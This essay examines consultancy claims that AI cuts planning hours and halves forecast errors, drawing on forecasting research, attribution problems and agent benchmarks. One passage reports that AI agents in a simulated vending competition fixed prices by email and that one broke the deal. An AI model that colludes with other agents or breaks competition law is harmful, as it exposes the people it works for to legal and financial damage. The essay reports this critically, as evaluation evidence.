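The formula assumes that forecast errors follow a bell curve, are unrelated from week to week, and average zero. A steady bias is especially damaging. If the forecast is 100 pumps too low every week, the company will be short by 400 pumps after four weeks, which uses up nearly all of the 410 in reserve. ASCM advises fixing the bias in the forecast itself.

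Halving the average error also doesn't necessarily halve the standard deviation. Suppose a forecast misses by 30 pumps in each of nine ordinary weeks and by 90 in a promotion week, an average of 36. If the new system misses by only 10 in ordinary weeks but still by 90 in the promotion week, the average halves to 18. Assuming the overestimates and underestimates cancel out, the standard deviation falls only from about 40 to 30, so safety stock would fall by a quarter.

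Then there are late deliveries. When the lead time varies independently of sales, the usual method replaces the last two terms of the formula with a combined figure:

√(lead time × error variance + average sales² × lead-time variance)

If the pump company sells 1,000 pumps a week and the lead time has a standard deviation of half a week, it needs about 1,313 pumps of safety stock. Halving the forecast error cuts this by only 16%, to about 1,104, because most of the stock covers late deliveries. Even these numbers are rough. *Determining Safety Stock in the Presence of Stochastic Lead Time and Demand* gives examples in which the standard procedure produces results far from the intended ones.

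### When better accuracy doesn't help

Sometimes a better forecast changes no decision. Suppose the old system forecasts sales of 13,000 pumps for April, the new one forecasts 12,000, and customers want 11,000. The error has halved from 18% to 9%. But the factory can make only 10,500, so it runs at full capacity under either forecast and the company sells the same number of pumps. Safety stock can also be irrelevant, since ASCM notes that a company that can wait for an order before making the product doesn't need any.

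More accurate forecasts can coincide with worse service. In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) tested 38 forecasting methods on data from a spare-parts contractor. They replayed 20,330 real orders and counted an order as filled only if every part was available. The more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders, with a rank correlation of −0.555 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). The most accurate method, a weighted moving average, filled 56% of orders. Croston's method, designed for occasional demand, ranked 35th for accuracy but filled 86%, with about 48% more stock.

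A typical part had no orders in 70% of months. Croston's method tended to forecast too much demand, and the surplus acted as extra safety stock. When Chin and colleagues instead gave each method the service factor that minimised its costs, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the problem therefore came from applying one stock rule to every forecast. On retail data with steadier sales, and with a simpler measure of service, more accurate methods did tend to give better service (a correlation of +0.36).

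The pump company's main models probably resemble the retail products, and its repair kits probably resemble the spare parts. It could check by running both sets of forecasts through its own ordering rules for the past year and comparing how many orders it would have filled and how much stock it would have held with each. *The future of forecasting competitions* recommends measuring such results directly where possible, and counting the staff time spent revising forecasts as part of their cost.

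## How much can one company's result show?

Even if the company's planning takes 83% fewer hours and its forecasts miss by about half as much, as McKinsey reports, another company considering such a system would still want to know whether the AI caused the improvement and whether to expect a similar one.

### What caused the improvement?

The simplest way to measure a project like this is to compare the year before it with the year after. Say the pump company spent 600 hours on each quarterly plan last year and 102 this year. Other things will have changed besides the AI. The company may have moved its sales and factory data into one database. Sales and finance may have agreed to count a pump when it leaves the warehouse. The finance director, who had promised results to the board, may have come to every planning meeting, so people sent their numbers on time.

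Even if the company knew what each change could save, the AI's share of the savings would depend on the order in which the changes were made. Suppose the database would save 200 hours and the counting rule 150. If the company makes both changes first, 250 hours are left, and the AI cuts them to 102, a saving of 148. If it installs the AI first, the AI might save 400 hours by handling the messy data, and the other changes would save only the last 98. The total saving is 498 hours either way, but the AI's share is 30% in the first case and 80% in the second. For a buyer that could fix its data and procedures anyway, the lower figure is more useful.

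Consultancies themselves often give the software a minor share of the credit. *The CFO's AI Agenda*, by BCG and the business software maker SAP, attributes 70% of it to organisation, workforce and skills. That figure is a rule of thumb, and I wouldn't use it to calculate how much of any particular result came from the software.

Forecast error also depends on the market. Suppose the pump company's error fell from 20% to 10%, but a simple forecast that repeats last year's sales would have missed by 30% in the first year and 15% in the second. The company's error was two thirds of the simple method's error in both years, so its forecasts improved because sales became easier to predict, and the new system added nothing. Any company with old sales records can make this check in an afternoon. Planners also spend fewer hours on the plan in a calm market, because they have fewer surprises to work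 into it.

A before-and-after comparison is even less use for separating the predictive model from the agents. These invented figures show what the pump company would need to know, assuming it had already fixed its data and procedures:

| System | Hours per plan | Forecast error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 600 | 20% |
| Predictive model only | 480 | 12% |
| Agents only | 240 | 17% |
| Both | 102 | 10% |

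In this example, the agents save most of the hours and the model removes most of the error. But a company that installs both at once sees only the top and bottom rows, which are consistent with very different numbers in the middle rows. If the model alone had cut the error to 10%, for example, a company that cared only about accuracy could skip the agents.

### Would another company get the same result?

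If a consultancy installed the same system for ten clients, they might save 5, 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 40, 52 and 83% of their planning hours, an average of 30%. The consultancy could then write an article about the best client and accurately report a saving of 83%.

Some of the best client's result may also be luck, such as an unusually quiet quarter during the measurement. If luck accounted for half of the variation among the ten clients, a reasonable guess for the best client's next saving would be about 57%, halfway between its own result and the average. Luck probably affects hours less than forecast errors, because hours tend to be fairly steady from one plan to the next.

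One client's success also doesn't show how many other clients never finished their projects. McKinsey's *Seizing the agentic AI advantage* estimated in 2025 that about 90% of AI uses designed for a specific business function were stuck in the pilot stage, and a company that starts a planning project takes on that risk. The odds have probably improved since then. McKinsey's latest survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%, so their odds may not have improved.

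Software development is a useful comparison because companies adopted AI agents there early. In *The 25 percent problem (McKinsey)*, Neely (2026) reports McKinsey's finding that only about 25% of companies using AI tools in software engineering had significantly improved their pace or output. Neely, a technology adviser, suspects that programmers produce code faster but the code still waits in the same queues for review and release. A business plan prepared faster is delayed in much the same way if it has to wait for a monthly management meeting.

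The percentage saved also depends on the starting point. If a well-run competitor already plans in 200 hours, and the same system brings it down to the same 102, it saves 49% instead of 83%. The pump company gains more because it was doing worse. Its result is still relevant to others, since plenty of companies plan badly. In a BCG survey, more than three quarters of planning leaders named forecast inaccuracy and misalignment as a pressing problem.

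Companies also tend to buy a new system after a bad year, and a better year usually follows a bad one whatever they buy. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose the pump company's forecast errors over four years were 13, 15, 12 and 24%. The last was high because a hardware chain went bankrupt. The company installs AI, and the next year's error is 12%, which is half the previous year's but only a quarter below the four-year average of 16%, and 10% below the average of the three normal years.

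Finally, the company in a case study may have spent more than others can. BCG wrote in 2023 that an AI-driven system for integrated business planning could cost tens of millions of dollars, and often more than $100 million at large corporations. Such systems may be getting cheaper. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

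### Why the result still matters

The 83% cut is still interesting because a single example is enough to disprove a manager's belief that planning can't be done in a fifth of the time. That is true even if McKinsey picked the example from a hundred clients, although such selection would distort an estimate of what is typical.

Waiting for more examples also has a drawback. A BCG consultant describes an insurer in Asia that wanted a finance system to reconcile every transaction automatically and close the books on a rolling basis. BCG tested the design and judged it workable. The insurer then asked for the names of ten insurers that had done it, and there were none. "You cannot benchmark your way to innovation," the consultant says, and recommends a small trial instead. The consultant sells such trials and so benefits from this advice, but some company does have to try a new system first.

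The size of the saving also rules out some ordinary explanations. A quiet market might spare planners a round or two of revisions, but it probably wouldn't remove five-sixths of the work. If the company had spent about 600 hours on every plan for years and then 102 on each of the next four, it could conclude without a control group that the project had worked. It could see which meetings and spreadsheets had been eliminated. It still wouldn't know how much of the saving came from the AI, but that may not matter to a buyer who intends to copy the whole project, including the new procedures.

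This argument is much weaker for the forecasts. Forecast errors can easily double or halve from one year to the next without any change in method, so the 50% figure needs a comparison of the old and new methods over the same months, such as a parallel run.

There is also a good argument that averages are too pessimistic. Suppose that 80 of 100 companies add an AI assistant to their old process and save 5% of their hours, while the other 20 redesign the process and save 70%. The average saving is 18%, although no company saves that amount. The auto-parts manufacturer in McKinsey's article on financial planning is still working to connect its operational and financial plans, so a survey now might find that AI had achieved little there.

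BCG reports a gap of this kind. It says assistants and isolated bots raised productivity by 10 to 20%, and 60% of companies got no material value from these earlier, task-focused projects. By contrast, it says pioneers that redesigned whole processes tripled their productivity or cut cycle times by 80%. Such pioneers still seem to be rare. According to a report by McKinsey's AI division, summarised in the news article *AI Delivers Bigger Gains Only When Companies Redesign Workflows* (2026), 62% of companies are experimenting with agents but few have scaled them.

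A company can't simply decide to be one of the 20, which weakens this defence. If half of all attempted redesigns stall, a company starting one should expect a result between the two. The argument can also become impossible to disprove, because a consultancy can call any disappointing project incomplete. To avoid that, the consultancy would have to define a completed redesign before it knew the results, for instance as one where every business unit had stopped using the old spreadsheets.

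### How the figures compare with other consultancies'

Other firms publish similar-looking figures. *How AI can Revolutionize Planning Processes*, from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, reports less planning effort and fewer errors. The Hackett Group (2026), which sells benchmarks and AI consulting, released supply-chain estimates in October. BCG has published general figures and a result from one deployment of its own AI agent.

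| Source | Figure | Work covered | Basis | What the firm sells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McKinsey | 20–30% more efficient | Everything a financial planning team does | Estimate of what AI agents make possible | Consulting and AI implementation |
| Oliver Wyman | 40% less planning effort, planning errors halved | Planning of production, maintenance and materials | The firm's experience, with no named case | Consulting |
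| BCG, one deployment | Over 90% of the work automated in nine months | Reports and answers to managers' questions about results | One deployment | Consulting and AI implementation, including this agent |
| BCG, 2024 | Productivity up 20–30%, forecasts 20–40% more accurate | Finance departments | General figures for automated planning | Consulting and AI implementation |
| The Hackett Group | Forecast error down by up to 52%, staffing needs down 15–24% | Supply chains, from planning to delivery and returns | A model | Benchmarks, consulting and AI software |

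These figures measure different things, so their average doesn't show that AI saves about half of all planning work. Automating 90% of the work saves less than 90% of the hours, because people have to check the output. If checking takes a fifth of the time the automated work used to take, the saving is 72%. A 20 to 30% rise in productivity means doing the same work in 17 to 23% fewer hours, whereas an 83% cut in hours means productivity has risen almost sixfold.

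How much work a figure covers makes an even bigger difference. If planning takes up 30% of a finance team's time, an 83% cut in planning hours saves 25% of the team's time, which is within McKinsey's general range of 20 to 30%. Hackett's staffing estimate covers warehouses, transport and returns as well as planning, so it should also be lower than 83%.

Some figures can't be turned into percentages. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, says automation and predictive forecasts save about 125 hours in demand forecasting. That would be 83% of a 150-hour process but 12.5% of a 1,000-hour one.

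The figures for errors are closer together, at about half for McKinsey, Oliver Wyman and Hackett, but only McKinsey's is for forecast error in a particular implementation, so the other two don't confirm it. Oliver Wyman counts planning errors, such as an airline scheduling overnight maintenance at an airport without enough staff, which can happen even when the forecast is perfect. Hackett's 52% is the upper end of what it models as achievable. Le Monde Informatique's *Supply chain : l'IA pourrait réduire les commandes urgentes de 59 %* describes Hackett's figures as a target scenario built from comparisons between organisations.

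The figures from single cases, 83% and 90%, are far higher than the general figures, which are mostly 20 to 40%. This could be because consultancies write about their best clients. It could also be because single cases cover one narrow process while general figures cover whole departments, and we can't tell from the published numbers which matters more. Age also explains part of the gap, since BCG's general figures date from 2024 and AI agents have improved a great deal since then.

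### A study that would answer both questions

A large company could find out what caused its savings by randomly choosing which business units get the planning system first, which researchers call a staggered rollout. This would add little cost, because companies seldom install a planning system everywhere at once.

For example, a manufacturer with 16 business units could first give all of them the new database and simpler procedures, then wait two quarters for people to get used to them. It would then randomly assign four units to use the predictive model, four to use the agents, four to use both, and four to continue without AI for another year. This would fill in all four rows of the earlier table. Every unit would record hours in the same way, including time spent checking the AI's work, and the company would choose its measure of forecast error before the trial began.

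The waiting units show what would have happened anyway. Suppose planning hours fall from 600 to 150 in the units with both kinds of AI, and from 600 to 500 in the waiting units because the market has calmed down. A before-and-after comparison gives a saving of 75%, and a comparison with the waiting units gives 70%, so the correction is small. The correction is larger if forecast error falls from 20% to 10% in the units with AI and from 20% to 14% in the waiting units. The before-and-after comparison then gives a reduction of 50%, while the comparison with the waiting units gives only 29%.

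With four units in each group, one factory closure could distort the result of such a trial, so the company should follow the units for several quarters and compare each with its own past as well. Planners in a waiting unit might borrow the new tools from colleagues, which would make the AI look less useful, or put off tedious data work because the agents are coming, which would make it look more useful. The company should compare units that are just starting with units that are still waiting, because those that have had the system for a year may still be getting better at using it.

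A trial in one company can't establish what happens in others, although large differences among its 16 units would be a warning that other companies' results could differ too. To find out what happens across companies, a consultancy would have to list every client that starts a planning project in a given year, before anyone knows the results, and then publish every outcome. Clients could stay anonymous. The list should record how each client planned beforehand, so that a company with 1,000 spreadsheets could look up others like it. A client that gave up after four months would stay on the list, with its hours on the project counted as a loss.

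## Can AI halve forecast errors, judging by independent tests?

Forecasting competitions compare methods more fairly than case studies do, because all entrants forecast the same data and the organisers score them the same way. The competitions show how much accuracy a better method can add, but they can't establish what happened at the company in McKinsey's case.

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest in which 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of sales at Walmart. The organisers gave them daily sales from more than five preceding years for 3,049 products in ten American stores, along with prices, holidays and the days when shoppers could use food assistance.

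The organisers scored each forecast by comparing its squared errors with those of a naive method, which assumes that tomorrow's sales will equal today's. They gave more weight to products with higher revenue, and averaged the scores across 12 levels of detail, from one product in one store to total sales in all ten stores.

The winner, an undergraduate in South Korea, had an error 22.4% lower than that of the best simple benchmark. That benchmark was exponential smoothing, which forecasts from past sales and gives the most weight to recent sales. The winning entry averaged six forecasts for each product, all made with LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees.

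Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat exponential smoothing, and more than half failed to beat the naive method. Another 257 teams had submitted a forecast that beat exponential smoothing but chose a different one as their final entry. A company also has to choose a model before it knows what it will sell.

The winner's advantage depends heavily on which method it is compared with. This table, calculated from the scores Makridakis and colleagues published, shows how much lower the winner's error was than that of four simpler methods.

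| Simpler method | All 12 levels | Total sales | One product in one store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the last day's sales | 70% | 90% | 29% |
| Repeat sales from the same day last week | 39% | 64% | 25% |
| Croston's method | 46% | 78% | 5% |
| Exponential smoothing | 22% | 53% | 3% |

The same set of forecasts could therefore support a claimed improvement of anywhere from 3% to 90%. For total sales, the winner's error was less than half that of even exponential smoothing. Some of that may be luck, since total sales are a single series over 28 days, but the 50 best teams also averaged a 40% improvement on total sales. For individual products, they averaged only about 3%. Makridakis and colleagues explain that sales of individual products are volatile, which makes trends and seasonal patterns hard to detect.

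### Pretrained forecasting models

The models that won M5 learned from Walmart's own sales. Researchers have since developed forecasting models pretrained on large, varied collections of other data. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that these models continue a series of past sales much as a language model continues text, and that they can do this for a new product without further training.

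*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 methods on 100 forecasting tasks, 20 of them in retail and the rest in areas such as energy and healthcare. The baseline repeated the value from the same point in the previous season. Amazon's pretrained model Chronos-2 had a 35.5% lower error than this baseline, compared with 21.7% for LightGBM and 16.4% for a combination of statistical methods. Chronos-2's error was therefore about 23% lower than the statistical combination's, very close to the winner's margin over exponential smoothing in M5.

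Several of the researchers worked at Amazon and also helped develop Chronos-2, so this isn't a fully independent test. But competitors use the benchmark too, and some have since outperformed Chronos-2. According to Google Research's *TimesFM-3*, Google's model now ranks first among pretrained models on this benchmark and two others. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report on a competing model, also ranks TimesFM-3 above that model.

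Another problem is that the test data are public, so a pretrained model may already have learned from them. Shchur and colleagues ask developers to disclose this, and they replace the affected results with those of an older model. A company can avoid the problem by testing the models on its own unpublished sales data.

*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) reports a test on 30 datasets that came much closer to a halving. The best pretrained model, a small version of Amazon's Chronos-Bolt, had an average error of 0.88 on a standard scale, 49% lower than exponential smoothing's 1.71. But the naive method scored 1.41 without needing a model. A company using exponential smoothing on these data could have got more than a third of the improvement by switching to the naive method.

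It's less clear whether a company should train such a model further on its own sales. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) found that further training consistently improved accuracy. But in the test on 30 datasets, a low-compute form of further training raised the small Chronos-Bolt's average error from 0.88 to 1.04.

Giving a model more information seems to help more reliably. Shchur and colleagues ran Chronos-2 on 42 tasks with and without related data such as prices and promotions. The extra data raised the model's improvement over the baseline from 40.9% to 47.0%, on a score that also measures how well a model estimates the range of possible outcomes. *t0* (2026) gives a similar gain of 6.3 percentage points for a different model on tasks where some information about the future is known. A company usually knows its planned prices and promotions, so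 it should give them to its forecasting model.

Older methods are still competitive in retail. In *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025), decision-tree models forecast store sales best, with an error about 27% lower than a naive method's. In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) compared LightGBM, several pretrained models and a neural network that tracks how each product responds to prices and promotions. They used public data from four retailers, including Walmart. A plain average of LightGBM and the neural network had the lowest error in 22 of 27 combinations of dataset and level of detail.

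LightGBM was more accurate than the neural network for fast-selling and heavily promoted products. But for products it hadn't trained on, its forecasts were sometimes only two thirds of actual sales, while the neural network's stayed within 11% of actual sales. Iyer and Dabbeeru advise companies to repeat every comparison on their own data, even where a method lost in the original tests. They tuned LightGBM and the neural network but ran the pretrained models as published, which probably put those models at some disadvantage.

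The forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman is also fairly cautious. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), he calls pretrained models "a real shift in how forecasts get produced", but recommends a 2024 paper whose title describes them as not yet as good as hoped. The models have improved since 2024, but none of these tests shows them halving the errors of a good statistical method across a broad range of data.

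### Planners' adjustments

A company's old process often includes planners' judgment as well as a statistical method. According to Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, supply-chain companies most commonly use a computer system to make the first forecast, which planners then adjust. In that older study of four companies, large adjustments tended to help and small ones often did harm.

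Adjusting forecasts also takes time. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin found that planners in four large companies made too many adjustments, and asked whether halving the number would hurt accuracy. If it wouldn't, a company could save hours and reduce its errors by making fewer adjustments, without AI.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Lowering a forecast usually improved it, particularly when the reduction was large, while raising one was more likely to make it worse.

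That pattern suggests optimism, which is understandable when people want to hit a sales target. A planner might lower the April forecast for a good reason, such as a hardware chain cancelling an order, but might also raise it because a sales manager feels good about the spring. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the computer lacked, and planners seemed to react to irrelevant signals instead. A statistical correction for their bias improved the adjusted forecasts, so a company can keep the adjustments and still remove some of the error they introduce.

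Banning adjustments altogether would be a mistake. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where some merchants could change the forecast inputs to the software that managed their stock. The experiment measured profit rather than forecast error, and allowing these changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with leaving everything to the software. A fully automated process could therefore save more hours but earn less money.

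These studies help explain how a company can report a much larger gain than researchers find. Suppose the pump company's old process has an error of 20%. Sales managers habitually raise the forecasts, and dropping those changes would reduce the error to 16%. The company's spreadsheets also ignore the seasons, and a good statistical method would reduce the error to 13%. A pretrained model with an error 23% lower than that method's would then reduce it to 10%.

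The company has halved its error from 20% to 10%, but the AI model accounts for only 3 of those 10 percentage points. A competitor that already had an error of 13% would reduce it by only 23% with the same model.

### Tests of AI agents

A planning system may also use agents to decide what to order, and an accurate forecast is of little use if they order badly. Researchers often test this with the beer game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players can't communicate, and shipments typically take two weeks. Unsold stock and late orders cost money. A small change in customer demand tends to grow into large swings in orders at the factory, which researchers call the bullwhip effect.

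Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a language model in each of the four roles and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students. With no special help, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, were 77% lower. The best set-up's costs were 80% lower. An earlier generation of models had costs roughly twice as high as the students'.

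Those are large savings, but people are quite bad at this game. Many forget the beer they have already ordered and order it again. In the tests by Baek and colleagues, language models had a much smaller advantage over the ordering formula.

The agents were also unreliable. Long and colleagues repeated the same 25-week game 30 times with identical customer demand. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644. Qwen-3 4B's average was 1,585 and its worst was 2,847. Small differences in early orders changed the stock and the backlog, which led to bigger differences later, especially at the factory.

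Asking the model 10 or even 100 times and taking its most common answer didn't solve this. Long and colleagues conclude that the cause was a poor ordering policy, such as overreacting to late orders, rather than random variation in the answers. Giving each agent a fixed budget worked better and cut GPT-5 mini's average cost by 25%. Further training on the simulated supply chain improved reliability the most. The more advanced models did better when they saw only current customer demand than when they also received five weeks of history and an analysis.

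People are inconsistent too. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of language models also produced a bullwhip effect, but their orders varied much less than those of human players in earlier studies. The models that Long and colleagues tested are small and older, so current ones may well be steadier. The pump company could test its own planning system by running it ten times on the same April data. If the proposed motor orders differed by thousands, the company should limit how much an agent can order without approval.

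The beer game involves one simple decision a week. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a longer test from the company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. The score is the average over five runs. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500.

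Andon Labs also had agents compete against each other. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* in Vending Times. But the agents had started to coordinate their prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 4.6 had also formed a cartel in an earlier competition.

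These scores show that agents can run a simple business at a profit for a simulated year, but they only rank models against one another, so they don't show whether an agent would do better than a competent manager. A real company would have to forbid price fixing explicitly and check the agents' emails, because an agent that breaks competition law could cost it far more than better planning saves.

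### When errors can halve

Some forecast error is unavoidable, because nobody can know exactly how many customers will turn up. If customers buy independently and average demand is steady, the standard deviation of sales is about the square root of the average. For a pump model that sells an average of 100 units a month, that is 10 units, or 10%. Even a forecaster who knew the true average would typically miss by about this much.

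When the avoidable and unavoidable errors are unrelated, their squares add up:

Total error² = avoidable error² + unavoidable error²

If the company's error on this pump is 20%, the avoidable part is √(20² − 10²), or about 17%, and the company would have to eliminate all of it to halve the error to 10%. If the error is 15%, no system can halve it without new information, because 7.5% is below the unavoidable 10%. The company can halve its error only if that error is at least twice the unavoidable one.

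| Average monthly sales | Unavoidable error | Halving is impossible if the current error is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2% |

These figures are minimums, because sales vary more than the formula assumes. A builder may buy ten pumps at once, for example, and a wet spring can keep thousands of gardeners at home. The table helps explain why the M5 teams could improve so much on total sales and so little on individual products. It also gives companies reason to be suspicious of a supplier that promises to halve their errors on products that sell a few units a month.

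The unavoidable error can shrink when the company gets better information or forecasts later. If a hardware chain shares its promotion calendar, for example, a jump in sales that looked random becomes predictable. In M5, adding holidays and food-assistance days to one version of exponential smoothing cut its error on total sales by 25.5%, although it didn't help with individual products in individual stores. The leading teams made larger errors on individual products the further ahead they forecast. A company can therefore make its forecasts more accurate without a better model by updating them every week, but this only helps if it can still change its orders that late.

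A 50% cut in forecast error is quite plausible for total sales or large product groups if the old process ignored the seasons, left out promotions or included many optimistic adjustments. It is much less likely at a company that already uses a good statistical method, where the M5 and *fev-bench* results suggest a cut of around 20 to 25%. For a repair kit that sells about two a month, even a perfect model would typically miss by 71%, so the pump company would do better to keep a few extra kits in stock.

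## What becomes of the hours saved?

A company that cuts its planning hours still employs the people who worked them, so its costs don't fall until it does something with their time. At the pump company, 20 people each put 30 hours into the quarterly plan. An 83% cut would save each of them about 25 hours a quarter, or just under two hours a week. The total is 498 hours a quarter, roughly one full-time job, but all 20 people would still have most of their old work to do.

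The company could use the time to plan more often. At 102 hours per plan, planning every month would take 306 hours a quarter, about half of what a single plan used to take. Planning every two weeks would use up all the hours saved, and the company would then benefit only if the newer plans led to better decisions.

The company could also examine each plan more closely, or give people other work. BCG's *The Agentic Leadership Playbook* (2026) says finance departments invest too little in treasury, the management of a company's cash and financial risks. One appliance manufacturer was losing money every year through inefficient hedging, its protection against changes in things like exchange rates. Having an analyst fix a problem like that could be worth more to the company than all the hours saved on the plan.

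Cutting staff is easier when the saved hours come from a few people's jobs. If one analyst at the pump company had spent every week merging spreadsheets, the company might not hire a replacement when that analyst resigned. It can't easily cut payroll when 20 people each save two hours a week, because they also sell pumps, run the factory and keep the accounts.

People also spend some of the saved time reading and checking what the AI produces. In McKinsey's 2026 survey on AI, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 47% of middle managers and staff without management duties had experienced at least one strain from using AI at work, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. The strains included pressure to take on more work and feeling overwhelmed by the volume of AI output.

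### How planners' jobs change

BCG says that in many financial planning teams, 80% of the work is extracting and cleaning data, preparing and distributing forms, and doing simple calculations. At the telecommunications company McKinsey describes, the share was about 70%, and a thorough redesign moved more than 40% of the team's capacity away from data gathering and manual reporting. If both percentages refer to the same total, just under 30% of the team's time still goes to this work, a drop of around 57%. In a team of 50, that would mean about 15 people's worth of data work instead of 35.

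The company gave the staff other work to do, and McKinsey reports neither job cuts nor a measured rise in profit at the company.

McKinsey expects planning teams to have fewer analysts and more "business partners", finance staff who help the head of a region or product line make decisions. AI and a central analytics group would support both junior and senior partners. A new recruit at the pump company might start by asking the sales team why a hardware chain has cut its orders, instead of spending two years assembling sales files. McKinsey says the new teams are smaller but doesn't say by how much. Companies are also investing in skills that finance departments traditionally lacked, such as data governance and managing AI products, so some of the hours cut from planning may be added back in another department.

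The drawback is that junior analysts learn the business partly by doing the tedious work. The BCG consultant interviewed in the *Playbook* says senior finance staff used to train by doing ten to fifteen years of work that agents now do. The consultant suggests more classroom teaching, more apprenticeships, and giving people tasks that the company doesn't strictly need done.

Once a year, a junior analyst at the pump company could build the April forecast by hand and then compare it with the system's. This would use up some of the saved hours, but it's probably worth it. A company that relies on people to catch the AI's mistakes needs some who can recognize a bad forecast, and they won't learn how by approving good ones.

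### Do the savings reach profit?

The best-known figures on what happens to the hours saved come from McKinsey's annual survey. Tinkoff and colleagues collected answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy. About 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

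Among respondents who use AI in their own work, 80% said it had improved their productivity. But only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit (profit before interest and tax), about the same share as a year earlier. McKinsey classed 6% as high performers, meaning they attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. That share hadn't changed either, although the share of organisations scaling AI across the enterprise had risen from 38% to 44%.

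The 80% and 37% figures are both opinions, so comparing them doesn't show that more than half of the productivity gains never become profit. The 80% figure is people's opinion of their own work, which they may overestimate. The 37% figure is their opinion of a whole organisation's finances, which many of them can't see in detail, although executives made up much of the sample. Of the 1,490 people who answered the question about their own work, 654 were at the level of chief executive or finance chief, and only 195 had no management duties.

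Companies report a lower figure for the company as a whole. In a Banque de France survey of French firms with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI, and 31% of those users had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026).

McKinsey's results for individual departments are more useful for planning. About 31% of respondents whose organisations use AI in strategy and corporate finance said it had reduced that department's costs over the past year. About half of that 31% reported savings of 10% or less, and only 6% of all those asked reported 20% or more. In supply chain management, 41% reported lower costs, again mostly by 10% or less.

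These modest reductions are compatible with a very large saving in planning if planning is only a small part of the department's costs.

### Why profit might not rise

The profits may come later, because a company pays for a new system before it saves anything, and people need time to learn to use it. Genre and Parpais found that French firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years. But expectations about AI have been unreliable so far. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, and in 2026 only 14% said it had. If delay is the main reason, the companies that adopted AI earliest should be the first to report higher profits, and the share reporting a profit effect should soon start to rise.

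Consultancies tend to blame unchanged procedures. Europa Press' *Solo una de cada cuatro empresas logra impacto real con la IA* (2026) describes a report by the consultancy Kearney and the World Economic Forum, in which only 25% of companies said AI was having a significant business impact. The report recommends redesigning whole processes instead of adding AI to existing ones. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three quarters of high performers said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents.

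But high performers are rare even among companies that redesign. The survey had 92 high performers and 1,429 other respondents whose organisations use AI. Those percentages imply that about 68 high performers and 357 others had redesigned their workflows, so only about 16% of the redesigners were high performers. Among respondents whose organisations hadn't redesigned workflows, the share was about 2%. Redesign may therefore considerably improve a company's chances of a 5% effect on profit and still usually not produce one. Some of the difference may also arise because profitable, well-run companies can more easily afford a redesign.

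The cost of AI also reduces the savings. About one in five respondents said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of operating costs. EconoTimes reports a McKinsey estimate that AI could cost as much as 20% of existing labour spending in product development as agents take on more work. At 20%, a department that spends $1 million a year on staff would pay $200,000 for AI. If the agents saved 25% of the labour, the net saving would be $50,000.

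Finally, the gains may be real but too small to notice in a whole company's accounts. Suppose a manufacturer with $500 million in revenue and $50 million in operating profit makes four plans a year, each taking 1,000 hours at $80 an hour. An 83% cut would save 3,320 hours a year, worth about $266,000. Even if the company cut its payroll by that full amount, operating profit would rise by only 0.5%. McKinsey's threshold for a high performer would be $2.5 million, more than nine times as much.

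This last explanation is probably the strongest for planning, because it holds even when the project works perfectly. The manufacturer could gain much more from better decisions. If earlier price changes raised its profit margin by half a percentage point, it would earn the full $2.5 million. How well its planners use the saved hours could therefore matter more than how many hours they save.

### The cost of human review

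McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of a banking agent's variable costs (those that rise with the amount of work it does), and tokens most of the rest. McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. Oversight's large share therefore comes from the price of experts' time, since they check only a minority of runs.

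A company that spends 75% on review and 25% on tokens pays three dollars for review for every dollar of tokens. The table applies this ratio to the manufacturer's planning cycle, which originally cost $80,000. Each row adds review to the remaining 170 hours, on the assumption that the 83% figure doesn't count time spent checking the AI.

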